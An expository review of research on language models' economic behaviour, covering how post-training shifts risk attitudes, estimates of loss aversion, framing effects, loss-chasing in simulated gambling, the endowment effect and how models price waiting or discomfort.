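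Some of the evidence is weaker than it appears from the totals. Qwen models account for 97 of the 235 comparisons, and results from models in the same family are not independent. The first-round results for persuasion and negotiation are close enough that they could be due to chance, so only bargaining shows a clear reversal. One-shot games are also common in textbooks, so post-trained models may do well on them partly because they are better at recalling standard answers.

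All these counts measure how well models predict people's moves, not how the models would play. A transcript includes a person's earlier moves, so a model can use them to predict a stubborn player without playing stubbornly itself. Correlation also ignores the overall level of the predictions. If people accept 30% of low offers and 60% of high ones, a model that assigns acceptance probabilities of 80% and 95% can still correlate well with them. A score of 213 to 22 therefore doesn't show whether post-training made models more generous, greedier or neither.

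A larger study, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), tested models on records of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. Post-training made the models worse at predicting people's behavior in every area examined, including risky choices and economic games, with no exception for simple choices. The average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models, but it has grown in newer models. Among instruction-tuned Qwen models, it rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

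These findings seem to conflict with the 62-to-28 result on lotteries, possibly because the two tests gave models different information. Binz and colleagues gave models the record of a participant's whole session, so even a choice between lotteries could come after dozens of earlier choices by the same person. Shapira and colleagues presented each lottery problem on its own and compared the model's prediction with the share of people who chose each option. Base models may be better at using a person's history, which would explain both results, but neither study tests this directly.

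Post-training can also make a model better at predicting people, depending on which answers the training favours. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on records of human choices, predicted behaviour in new experiments better than its starting model did.

### Does training for good conduct make a model cautious?

An early experiment suggested that later training does change a model's attitudes to money. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, tuned copies of a Mistral 7B model on short examples of harmless, helpful or honest answers, and another copy on all 178 examples. In one example, a user asks how to make a bomb and the assistant declines.

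Each copy then received an imaginary $10 and could bet any part of it on a coin toss that would either double the bet or lose it. The starting model bet $6.98 on average. The harmless, helpful and honest copies bet $5.00, $4.98 and $4.62, and the copy trained on everything bet $1.82. The researchers also asked the models to describe their attitude to risk as an investor. Excluding refusals, the starting model's answers were risk-loving 81% of the time, and those of the copy trained on everything were risk-averse 98% of the time.

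This toss gains nothing on average, so a player with λ = 1 has no reason to prefer one stake over another, and a player with λ above 1 should stake nothing. The combined copy's low stakes could reflect a higher λ. But the harmless copy staked exactly $5.00 in all 100 runs, which looks more like a habit of choosing the middle than a particular weight on losses.

The experiment also had no copy tuned on 178 neutral examples, so it can't separate the effect of ethical content from the effect of tuning a small model on very little data. The starting model wasn't strictly a base model, since the company OpenPipe had already modified it. The effect also shrank with larger sums. The share of its money that the combined copy staked was 52 percentage points lower than the starting model's with $10, and 25 points lower with $500.

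A later version of the work, *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025), covers 50 models and reports that a 10% increase in a model's ethics score reduces its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%. The original result is therefore less likely to be peculiar to one Mistral model, but the effect is much smaller than the original fall from $6.98 to $1.82.

*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) found a small shift in the same direction when it compared released models at different stages of training. It used a 13-question test of risk tolerance from financial planning, on which a higher score means more tolerance. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 27.8 and the instruction-tuned version scored 25.6. For Qwen2.5-7B, the score fell from 26.9 to 22.7. All four scores count as average for a person.

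The test isn't ideal for a model that calculates average payoffs. One question offers a choice of $1,000 in cash, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 or a 5% chance of $100,000. The last option earns the most points for risk tolerance, but it also has the highest average payoff, at $5,000, so a model that simply picked the highest average would score as risk-tolerant.

Wang and colleagues also gave the models thousands of choices between lotteries. They then tried to predict each model's choices with a utility function, a rule that gives each amount of money a value. The best function predicted 70% of base Llama's choices and 94% of the instruction-tuned version's, where guessing would get half right. For Qwen, instruction tuning raised accuracy from 75% to 83%. Instruction tuning seems to make choices about risk more systematic as well as slightly more cautious, at least in these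 two small models.

Wang and colleagues write in their abstract that models trained on human ratings fit such functions poorly. But the two later-stage models with poor results are Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, at 74%, and a Llama model trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, at 60%. Neither result is much evidence about the effect of human ratings. Wang and colleagues add that reasoning models often got stuck in their reasoning and gave no final answer, which may have made their choices harder to predict.

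In all these comparisons, caution is a by-product of training for something else. Developers can also train a risk attitude directly, as *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) did with Llama 3.1.

### Conversation and calculation

Training on mathematics seems to change choices about risk more than training for good conduct does. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 people variations on three pairs of gambles. One pair offered a choice between an 80% chance of $5,000 and a certain $3,500. The researchers changed the order of the options, turned gains into losses, or replaced the stated probabilities with a list of past payoffs. They also asked the models for different kinds of explanation. They compared each model's pattern of choices with that of an imaginary player who always takes the higher average payoff.

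The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with the imaginary player. Conversational models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, had correlations below 0.5, and their choices often changed when the researchers swapped the options or described gains as losses.

Conversational models resemble people only loosely, so it is too simple to say that they keep the human attitude and reasoning models lose it. Among the best-known commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most human-like, but its choices had a correlation of only 0.42 with people's. Conversational models were also more sensitive than people to whether the gambles involved gains or losses. Much of the difference between conversational models and the calculating player is inconsistency rather than a stable human dislike of losses.

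To find the cause, Ge and colleagues compared open models that differed mainly in their later training. The standard version of Qwen2.5-7B behaved like a conversational model, and the version trained for mathematics behaved like a reasoning model. The ordinary and reasoning versions of Qwen3-30B and Olmo-3-7B differed in the same way. They conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is a key difference between the two kinds of model.

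Olmo 3's developers also released versions saved after each stage of post-training. In the first stage the model learns to imitate worked answers, in the second it learns from comparisons between better and worse answers, and in the third it is rewarded for answers that a program can check. When the prompt stated the probabilities, the reasoning version of Olmo-3-7B already chose very consistently after the first stage, and the later stages changed little. A four-number formula for risky choice predicted its decisions almost perfectly, with a correlation of 1.00.

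The developers then trained the conversational version from that first-stage reasoning model. After the conversational version's own first stage, the correlation was 0.80 and the choices were less decisive, so training on conversation can apparently undo some of the effect of training on reasoning.

The first stage may not always be enough, though. When the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model saw past payoffs instead of probabilities, the formula's correlation was only 0.61 after the first stage. It rose to 0.96 after the second and 1.00 after the third. The 32-billion-parameter model was already at 0.95 after the first stage, so the later stages may matter mainly for smaller models with harder inputs. With only three pairs of gambles, it is difficult to say more.

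The groups also differ in more than mathematical training, because reasoning models work through the problem before they answer. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found that models chose more consistently when their thinking mode was on. With thinking on, Qwen3-4B switched from a sure payment to a gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average payoff became larger. Some of the difference may therefore come from the written reasoning itself.

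Ge and colleagues asked conversational models for a brief mathematical explanation, which often moved them further from the calculating player than asking for one sentence did. But the prompt asked for the choice "plus" an explanation, so a model could choose first and produce the mathematics afterwards.

The gambles in these studies are also mostly bare numbers, which encourages models to calculate. In Payne's worded scenarios, such as the coach's last two minutes, the content influenced the thinking version of Claude more clearly than any other model. Whether a model calculated average payoffs had little to do with how much the framing changed its choices. A reasoning model that shows λ = 1 on a coin toss could still treat a loss differently in a story about a failing business.

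### What a prompt can still bring back

A model may stop showing an attitude by default and still be able to show it on request. Dierking and colleagues tested default behaviour and this ability separately, using questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions. With more training, they became worse at answering from the other side when explicitly prompted to.

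Most of these failures occurred because the models had become worse at recognising which answer expressed the other view, not because they refused to answer. Further training only on recognising the two views restored much of this ability and mostly left the new default in place. The experiment was about cultural values, and its training was deliberately one-sided. But if attitudes to money work the same way, a model trained hard towards caution would first stop gambling by default and later become bad at imitating a gambler.

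The combined Mistral copy shows signs of this, since it invested less than the starting model even when the prompt told both to be risk-loving. Ordinary instruction tuning had the opposite effect in Wang and colleagues' tests. Prompts that encouraged boldness or caution moved base Llama's risk score to 31 or 21 respectively, and the instruction-tuned version's to 42 or 15. The tuned model was slightly more cautious by default, but it adopted both attitudes more fully when prompted. One possible reason is that general instruction tuning rewards following many kinds of request, while the 178 examples all taught similar good conduct.

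Reasoning models can also return to a more emotional pattern. Tak and colleagues prompted Qwen3-4B to act as if it were afraid, and it turned down almost every gamble, even those with a much higher average payoff than the sure payment. Its written reasoning was often calm in tone. In the researchers' illustration, the model reasons that it should gamble but declines because the user wants it to show fear.

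## Gains, losses and risk

A model that refuses to risk $10 on a coin toss to win $15 could have any λ above 1.5, so researchers estimate λ by offering the model many gambles and fitting a formula to its choices. Most researchers take the formula from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979.

### What λ measures

Prospect theory treats each outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, which is usually what the person has now. A change of x dollars has the value

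v(x) = x^α for gains,

v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses.

The exponents α and β describe how quickly extra dollars lose importance. If they are below 1, going from $10 to $20 matters more than going from $110 to $120. The multiplier λ increases the weight of every loss. In the full theory, people also distort probabilities, for example by treating a small chance as larger than it is. The example below leaves that out because the win and the loss are equally likely.

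Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates for people were α = β = 0.88 and λ = 2.25. A person with these values would refuse a coin flip that wins $6 or loses $5, even though it gains 50 cents on average, because the win counts for 6^0.88 = 4.84 and the loss for 2.25 × 5^0.88 = 9.27. With the same α and β but λ = 1.09, GPT-4o's score before it was given any text about loss aversion, the loss counts for only 4.49 and the gamble is worth taking. It is worth taking whenever λ is below about 1.17.

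Researchers disagree about how loss-averse people are. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) compares models with two human benchmarks, the 2.25 from 1992 and an average of 1.96 from a 2024 meta-analysis. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses 2.63, from a 2010 study. The paper mentioned earlier that Yechiam co-wrote found almost no loss aversion. So "human-like" usually means a λ of about 2, but some researchers would expect an ordinary person to accept the $6-or-$5 gamble.

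### The same money, described in two ways

Kahneman and Tversky tested the idea of a reference point with two problems. In one, a person receives $1,000 and then chooses between a sure $500 more and an even chance of $1,000 more. In the other, the person receives $2,000 and then chooses between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. The safe option leaves $1,500 in both problems, and the risky one leaves either $1,000 or $2,000. Someone who cared only about the final amount would choose the same way both times, but most people take the sure gain in the first problem and gamble in the second.

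The value function predicts this switch. With exponents of 0.88, a sure $500 is worth 237 and an even chance of $1,000 is worth 218, so the sure gain has the higher value. For losses the two values become −237λ and −218λ, so the gamble has the higher value. Since λ multiplies both, its size doesn't affect the choice. The pair of problems can therefore show that someone judges outcomes from a reference point, but not that losses weigh more than gains.

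Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave twelve models from 2022 to 2024 these problems and other classic questions, 100 times each. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro made the same switch as people every time, changing their choice when the money was described differently. Llama 3 70B always took the safe option in both problems. On a separate question that tested loss aversion, GPT-4 never gave the loss-averse answer, even though it had always switched in the earlier problems. Llama 3 never gave it either, while Claude gave it 66 times and Gemini 88 times.

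The models may have recognised the problems, which are among the best known in the field. Each prompt also contained both versions, and so the whole textbook example, although the instructions told the model to treat them separately. Recall would likely produce a hundred identical answers, but so would a strong and consistent preference.

Bini and colleagues asked language models six questions about preferences, including some on patience and unknown odds. Newer models were 27 percentage points more likely than older ones to give the human answer. Large models were 33 points less likely than small ones to give the rational answer. They also gave the human answer more often, but that difference was not statistically significant. But on ten questions about beliefs, such as judging a probability from a sample, newer and larger models were more rational.

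Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may have made the models' preferences more like people's. Better knowledge of textbooks could also produce both trends, because a textbook gives the correct answer to a probability puzzle but mainly reports what most people do when choosing between gambles.

Telling the models to think like a rational investor raised the share of rational answers to questions about preferences by only 4.3 points, and telling them to think like an ordinary retail investor lowered it by 3.9 points. Adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility made no significant difference on the three questions taken from prospect theory.

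Adding a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's paper, with an instruction to avoid the mistakes it described, lowered the share of rational answers by 29 points. Reading about loss aversion also raised GPT-4o's λ in Yechiam and Tarabeih's study, but in this case the models moved towards the biases despite being told to avoid them.

The language a problem is written in can matter as much as whether it describes gains or losses. In a border dispute that Payne wrote, five models took a risk 33% of the time when the prompt described possible gains and 75% of the time when it described possible losses. Translating the dispute into French changed the figures to 60% and 75%. This removed most of the gap, which suggests that a fixed attitude to loss did not produce it.

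### Are newer models loss-averse?

In June 2026 Marks and Vollberg ran a larger test on nine post-trained models, most of them recent. Each choice was between a sure amount and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes, with sums between £0.20 and £12. The sure amount could be a gain, a loss or nothing. Each model made 90 choices in each of 30 runs, and every choice had its own prompt.

The λ values came from the gambles that set a possible gain against a possible loss. They ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, and seven of the nine were between 1.02 and 1.20. Whether a model accepts a gamble also depends on the exponents, so the third column of the table shows how large a win each model would need before it risked losing £10 on a fair coin, calculated from its fitted λ and exponents and rounded to the nearest 50p. With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 values, a person would need about £25. The last two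 columns cover all the choices, including those without a possible loss.

| Model | λ | Win needed to risk £10 | Took the gamble when it was better on average | Took the gamble when it was worse on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 1.03 | £10.00 | 99.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.08 | £10.50 | 99.2% | 2.6% |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.08 | £10.00 | 97.2% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.04 | £11.00 | 96.9% | 5.6% |
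| Kimi K2.5 | 1.05 | £11.00 | 94.3% | 10.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.19 | £10.50 | 83.5% | 10.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.03 | £11.00 | 73.0% | 21.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | £4.50 | 82.9% | 53.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.59 | £14.00 | 31.9% | 22.8% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 would accept a slightly smaller win than Kimi K2.5 would for the same risk (third column), although it looks noticeably more loss-averse if one compares only their λs. Llama 4 Maverick has the highest λ, 1.59, but this is weak evidence of loss aversion because it turned down most gambles, good or bad, and none of the formulas based on money fitted its choices well.

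Most models had a mild preference for safety. When the gamble's average payoff equalled the sure amount, every model except GPT-4o mini took the gamble less than 40% of the time. Choosing the sure amount loses no money on average, but it can push λ slightly above 1. In a version about buying shares, with each choice in its own prompt, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 never bought when the possible rise and fall were the same size. Any λ a little above 1 would fit that behaviour, so Marks and Vollberg decline to interpret the estimates from those runs.

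Tak and colleagues reached a similar result with Qwen3-4B in thinking mode. They offered it 50/50 gambles with a gain of G and a loss of L, and plotted the line along which it accepted half the time. For small sums, this line should be close to G = λL, where λ measures loss aversion. Qwen3-4B showed little sign of loss aversion. It also valued gains almost in proportion to their size and weighted probabilities nearly as stated.

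However, Qwen3-4B strongly preferred a gamble with a known 50% chance of winning to one with unknown odds. People usually have the same preference. The researchers had matched the gambles' average payoffs, so here too the model could choose the safer option without giving up any money on average.

Tak and colleagues then tried to make the model fearful by adding a pattern associated with fear to its internal activity. This mainly added an entry fee, a fixed amount that a gamble had to offer before the model would accept any loss. With λ = 1 and an entry fee of $3, for example, a player would want at least $8 to risk $5, and at least $53 to risk $50. In a formula with no entry fee, this wariness of losses would appear as a higher λ, and the estimate of λ would depend on the size of the gambles in the test.

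### How strongly models say they would feel

People often explain loss aversion by saying that losing money feels worse than winning the same amount feels good. To see whether models describe money this way, Marks and Vollberg also asked them to rate how they would feel about winning or losing an amount, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). These ratings show only how a model describes sums of money in terms of feelings.

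The researchers either put each outcome in a separate prompt, asked about the outcomes one at a time with the model's earlier answers visible, or listed them all together. All nine models did the version with separate prompts, but only GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 did the other two versions.

With separate prompts, the amount of money made little difference to the ratings. On the curve fitted to GPT-4o mini's answers, a win of 20 pence scores about 46 points out of a possible 50. The exponents for the nine models ranged from 0.01 to 0.37, far below the 0.88 that Tversky and Kahneman estimated from people's choices.

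Eight of the nine models also rated gains more strongly than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, rated wins of £6 to £12 at nearly the full +50 but losses of the same size at only about −25. For Llama 3.1 70B, the pattern held only for amounts above about £2.

This is the reverse of loss aversion, but people's reported feelings don't show loss aversion very clearly either. Marks and Vollberg based their task on a human experiment in which people rated gains and losses about equally. They also cite studies in which people expected to feel small gains more strongly than small losses, and the amounts in the gambling task were small, at most £12. So the models' ratings are unusual, but they differ less from people's ratings than from people's choices.

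When all the outcomes appeared together, the two models' ratings became almost proportional to the amounts, with exponents between 0.87 and 0.98. GPT-5 nano now rated gains and losses equally strongly, and Kimi rated losses slightly more strongly. The near-proportionality may have been partly a shortcut for completing a long list. In 25 of its 30 runs, GPT-5 nano used the amount as the rating, giving +12 for winning £12 and −12 for losing it.

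That shortcut can't be the whole explanation, because ratings also became more proportional when the models answered one question at a time and could see their earlier answers. The exponents then rose to between 0.34 and 0.56. It seems the models had no settled rating for a £5 win and worked one out from whatever else was in the prompt.

The ratings also did little to explain the choices. Gemini 3 Flash rated losses so mildly that it should have accepted many bad gambles if it had chosen according to its ratings, but it accepted only 5.6% of them. Marks and Vollberg also fitted the choices of GPT-5 nano and Kimi using each run's own ratings in place of the amounts of money. This gave a clearly better fit than the money-based formulas in only one case, which was Kimi in the gambling task when it could see its earlier answers. Even in that case, prospect theory fitted to each run separately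 did slightly better than the ratings.

This doesn't prove that the models have separate values for feeling and choosing. A choice, like the combined list, always presents at least two outcomes together, and in both cases the difference between gains and losses mostly disappears.

Post-training may not fully explain the cheerful ratings, even though people who rate answers may prefer a positive tone. Marks and Vollberg had earlier tested a base model, Llama 3.1 405B, by having it complete a sentence about its feelings. Its fitted ratings averaged +41 for winning £5 and −32 for losing it. They suggest that the pattern may come from human language, which contains more positive emotion words than negative ones.

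The result is preliminary because the provider withdrew the model before the test could be repeated, and the old prompt didn't state the chance of winning. If the result holds, pretraining on human text has given models a habit contrary to loss aversion, at least when they talk about feelings.

### Why estimates of λ disagree

Wang and colleagues fitted prospect theory to the choices of seven models and obtained values of λ, the weight given to losses relative to gains, from 0.01 to 4.00. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both scored 0.01. Taken literally, Llama's fitted values mean it would risk losing $100 on a fair coin toss to win 4 cents. Wang and colleagues interpret both scores as signs of irregular choices, which led the fitting procedure to push λ to the edge of its range.

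The estimate of λ closest to the human value of about 2 was 1.91, for Qwen2.5-14B. But the researchers considered the fit unreliable for this model and for Llama-3.1-8B, because their choices followed prospect theory poorly. A λ close to 2 is therefore evidence that a model weighs losses as people do only if the formula also predicts the model's choices.

The highest estimate, 4.00 for GPT-5 mini, may be at the edge of the allowed range, and it came from an unusual prompt. For GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning but prohibited expected-value calculations, which reasoning models tend to use on gambles. Marks and Vollberg imposed no such rule and found a λ of only 1.03 for the smaller GPT-5 nano. The two models differ, so the prohibition may explain only part of the gap.

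Estimates of λ can vary widely even for a single model. Wang and colleagues measured 1.21 for Qwen2.5-32B. In *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025) found 1.54 for a compressed version of the same model. λ fell to 0.80 whether they told the model to play as Joseph or as Kelly, so the character's gender made no difference, though having a character apparently did.

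How much loss aversion these numbers imply also depends on the exponents the formula applies to gains and losses. Corazzini and colleagues write that a λ of 1.54 means a gain has to be about 1.5 times as large as a loss to compensate for it, which would be right if the two exponents were equal and close to 1. But their exponents were 1.06 for gains and 0.93 for losses, so large gains count for relatively more. With these fitted values, the model would risk 100 to win about 85. The win would have to be larger than the loss only when the loss was below about 30. The amounts in the experiment ran from 20 to 200, so the fitted values imply that the model wasn't loss-averse over most of that range, even though λ was above 1.

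The age of the models explains part of the disagreement. Bini and colleagues tested older models, while many newer ones have been trained to reason. But the older models in Marks and Vollberg's experiment did not have λs near 2 either. GPT-4o mini scored 0.88 and Llama 3.1 70B scored 1.03. They differed from most of the newer models in accepting more bad gambles and refusing more good ones.

The choice of questions may therefore matter more than the models' age. Bini and colleagues took their loss-aversion question from an example in a widely read survey of behavioural finance. Marks and Vollberg drew new combinations of small sums for each run, so a model could hardly have memorised them. A model's refusal of a single textbook gamble also can't show whether its λ is 1.2 or 5.

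The fitted values changed again when Wang and colleagues replaced percentages with words such as "likely". They had first measured what probability each model assigned to each word. People rarely receive exact odds outside an experiment, so estimates from gambles with stated probabilities may not apply when a model has to judge whether a customer will "probably" pay.

### Betting again after a loss

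Each gamble in these experiments stands alone, so the experiments can't show whether a model chases its losses by betting more to win them back. Prospect theory predicts that some people will. A gambler who has lost $50 and still measures gains and losses from the starting sum is in the same position as someone facing the $2,000 problem, in which most people prefer a gamble to a sure loss. In both cases, the prediction comes from the curve of the value function and does not require a high λ.

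In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) tested six models for this behaviour with a simulated slot machine. The models, which included GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B, were small or are now old. Each game started with $100, and the model could stop at any time. The machine paid three times the stake with a probability of 30%, so every dollar bet lost 10 cents on average and the best strategy was not to play. However, some prompts withheld the odds, so models given those prompts couldn't work this out in advance.

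When every bet was $10, the models went bankrupt in at most 3.1% of games. When they could bet anything from $5 to $100, the rate rose to between 5% and 72%, depending on the model. After a loss, the share of its remaining money that a model bet rose by 58% on average with variable bets, compared with 10% with fixed bets.

The 58% figure overstates loss chasing. A $10 bet is 10% of $100 but 11% of the $90 left after a loss, so the share of money bet rises even if the bet stays the same. That accounts for the increase with fixed stakes. The measure also counts every decrease as zero, so a model that raised and lowered its bets at random would still appear to chase its losses.

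In a follow-up, Llama 3.1 8B went bankrupt in 2% of games when the experimenters set every stake at $70. The rate was 5% when the model chose one stake of up to $70 at the start and had to keep it, and 85% when it could choose again before every round. Letting it bet its whole balance did not raise the rate further (80%). Lee and colleagues conclude that the danger comes from being able to choose a new stake after a loss.

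Larger bets could explain part of that jump, since a player who loses $70 out of $100 can't cover another $70 bet. But GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash also went bankrupt more often, on average, when they could choose their stakes, even with a maximum bet of $10.

Some of what Lee and colleagues call loss-chasing may be a failure to stop rather than an attempt to win the money back. When it could bet up to $70, GPT-4o mini typically bet $15 to $20 and played for 17 to 20 rounds. Players lose money on this machine on average, so playing that long is risky even without raising the bets.

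The models also became more reckless when the prompt invited them to set their own target. In a second game, they chose each round whether to leave or make one of three investments, all of which lost money on average. The invitation raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%, but an instruction to maximise the reward made no difference.

The models that set their own targets raised them during play in 25% to 37% of games. A target can justify gambling, but a player working towards a fixed one would stop on reaching it. Raising the target fits poorly with the calculated pursuit of a goal and resembles the behaviour of human gamblers. Lee and colleagues found little sign, however, that the models were copying a gambler in the prompt. When they added an example of a player who kept raising the stakes, bankruptcy rose in only one of six combinations of model and betting rule.

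## The endowment effect and the prices models put on things

Loss aversion should also show up in ordinary buying and selling, where the outcomes are certain. Economists measure it there by comparing two prices. Willingness to pay is the most someone would give for a thing they don't own, and willingness to accept is the least they would take for a thing they do own. For something as cheap as a mug, the two should be almost equal, because owning one hardly changes a person's wealth. But people often ask for far more than they would pay, and this gap is called the endowment effect.

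The classic evidence comes from experiments that Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler published in 1990. They gave coffee mugs to half of a group of students and let the whole group trade them for real money. The typical owner wanted about $5.25, while the typical non-owner would pay no more than $2.25 to $2.75. In another version, some students without mugs chose between receiving a mug and receiving a sum of money. These "choosers" faced the same outcomes as the owners, a mug or cash, but their median price was $3.12, close to the buyers' $2.87 and well below the owners' $7.12.

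Loss aversion is the usual explanation for the endowment effect. If gaining a mug is worth m dollars to a chooser, the chooser will take the money once it reaches m dollars. An owner who sells loses the mug, and if that loss counts λ times as much as the gain, the owner will ask for λm dollars. The medians of $7.12 for owners and $3.12 for choosers imply a λ of about 2.3.

### Owning a mug in a prompt

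The students could hold their mugs and take them home, while a model only reads a sentence saying it owns one. That sentence may lead the model to play an owner and ask the price an owner would. It may make no difference, if the model gives the usual shop price of a mug as both its buying and selling price. Or it may suggest a particular kind of sale, such as clearing out a cupboard, in which people accept less.

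In an early test, Suri, Slater and colleagues (*Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?*, 2023) asked GPT-3.5 to imagine a coin collector who found an extremely rare coin two years ago and has just found an identical one. A museum asks for one of the two. GPT-3.5 kept the coin found first in 37 of 40 runs, as did 34 of 40 people. GPT-3.5's most common reason was sentimental value, and most of the people mentioned attachment or nostalgia.

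However, the collector owns both coins, so the story doesn't compare an owner with a non-owner. Suri and colleagues also left out prices because ChatGPT was reluctant to answer questions about money. The story also hints at the human answer, since a writer continuing it would naturally make the collector fond of a coin kept for two years.

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) used a test closer to the mug experiments, which Itzhak and colleagues later ran on their tuned models. In one prompt, the model owns an asset and gives the least it would accept for it. In another, it doesn't own the asset and gives the most it would pay. The score is the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one, so a model that asks for twice what it would pay scores 0.5. GPT-4o scored 0.06. The endowment effect also ranks near the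 bottom of the 30 biases by average score across the 20 models.

GPT-4o scored 0.62 for loss aversion in the same set of tests. If loss aversion caused an endowment effect in models, the two scores would probably be closer. But the loss-aversion score may be too high. In the test, a model chooses between a sure gain, say $100, and an even chance of losing that amount or winning more than twice as much. If the win is $250, the gamble is worth only $75 on average, so a model can prefer the sure $100 without being loss-averse.

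### Selling for less than one would pay

Tak and colleagues asked models to price mugs, notebooks, umbrellas and other small goods. In one prompt, they told the model it had just received the new item and asked for the minimum price it would accept. In the other, they told the model it did not own the item and asked for the maximum it would pay. On average, Qwen3-4B would sell for $5.17 and buy for $7.89. The other models, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families, also gave lower selling prices than buying prices.

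This reversal could be more costly than the human endowment effect, which makes people miss some good trades. If Qwen3-4B acted on its stated prices, a trader could sell it an average item for $7.89, buy it back for $5.17 and make $2.72 each time. By the mug formula, these prices imply a λ of about 0.66, whereas the model's choices between gambles gave a λ close to 1.

Tak and colleagues suspected that the model interpreted selling as getting rid of something. When they tried a prompt in which the owner wanted to get rid of the item, the price fell from $5.17 with the plain question to $3.84. When the item was an unexpected gift that someone else wanted to buy, the price was $4.13. They suggest that post-training may also teach models to name a fair price rather than a self-interested one.

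The words "minimum" and "maximum", which the prompts put in capitals, are another possible cause. A model with no valuation of its own might rely only on the range of prices at which mugs sell, giving the bottom of the range when asked for a minimum and the top when asked for a maximum. Offering the model a choice between a mug and a sum of money, as in the choosers' version, would avoid both words.

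The studies used models released years apart (GPT-3.5 and Qwen3-4B), different objects (a rare coin and a notebook) and different tasks (choosing between two coins and setting a price), so they don't establish that a story brings out the endowment effect and a bare price question doesn't. A story also isn't enough by itself, since the gift story lowered the price. A better test would ask one model for buying and selling prices for a new mug and for an identical one it had owned for two years. If the selling price exceeded the buying price only for the older mug, the model would be responding to the suggestion of attachment rather than to ownership.

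Purchase history seems to matter when models trade. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that trading agents were more likely to sell assets that had risen in price since they bought them, even after accounting for the prices they expected in future. Economists call this the disposition effect when human investors do it. Yet when Malberg and colleagues asked models which of two assets they would sell, the models strongly preferred to sell the one that had fallen.

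In *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), models bid less in auctions when the prompt gave them a starting sum and described the payment as a deduction from it. The highest bidder won but paid the second-highest bid, so the best strategy was to bid exactly what the item was worth to the bidder. The models bid too little by 2.67 on average, and by 3.40 with the starting sum. The shortfall grew by about as much when the prompt simply described the payment as a loss, so owning the money may not be the cause.

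### What an hour of waiting is worth

In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) measured how models trade money against discomfort. Six models each acted as an assistant deciding for a user. In one case, the user had arrived for an appointment and could get a partial refund by waiting longer. The model answered yes or no to refunds from €0.10 to €1,000, and its price was the refund it accepted half the time.

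| Model | One-hour wait | 5 km walk | One-hour wait for food | Electric shock at half the user's pain tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €2.57 | €2.15 | €1.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €1.64 | €4.19 | €1.07 |
| DeepSeek V3 | €1.82 | €4.03 | €5.93 | €1.33 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €22.25 | €23.18 | €148.74 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €2.84 | under €0.10 | over €1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €8.57 | €52.47 | €4.77 |

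The models differ in more than the value they put on a euro. GPT-4o's prices were about 5.5 times Llama's for both kinds of waiting, but 14 times Llama's for the walk and 139 times for the shock. If the two models differed only in how much they valued money, the ratio would be the same for every experience. Claude's price for an hour's hunger was eleven times its price for the shock, while GPT-4o priced the shock much higher than the hunger.

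People also disagree about such things, so the differences between models don't rule out a consistent exchange rate within each one. Changing the wording of the prompt is a better test of consistency. Cedro and colleagues varied the prompt for the one-hour wait in ten ways, such as naming the kind of appointment, mentioning the user's gender or translating the prompt. GPT-4o's price ranged from €2.49 to €10.88, and Claude's from €5.94 to €29.99. Llama's stayed between €0.92 and €0.96 in every English version, but rose to €6.14 in French and to more than €1,000 in Chinese.

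It might be reasonable to ask for more money to delay a doctor's appointment than a haircut, but translating the prompt shouldn't make an hour a thousand times more valuable. The cost of living in the countries concerned doesn't explain the pattern either.

Some answers don't fit any exchange rate between money and inconvenience. DeepSeek tended to reject refunds of exactly €10, €100 or €1,000 for waiting, even when it accepted slightly smaller ones. Every model was reluctant, in at least one of the four situations, to accept money for no inconvenience. When the researchers asked why, the models often replied that such an offer was suspicious. People distrust free money too, and an assistant may be right to worry about a scam. Both problems were less common when the models reasoned before answering. Reasoning also lowered all six models' prices for the one-hour wait, though Llama's hardly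 changed.

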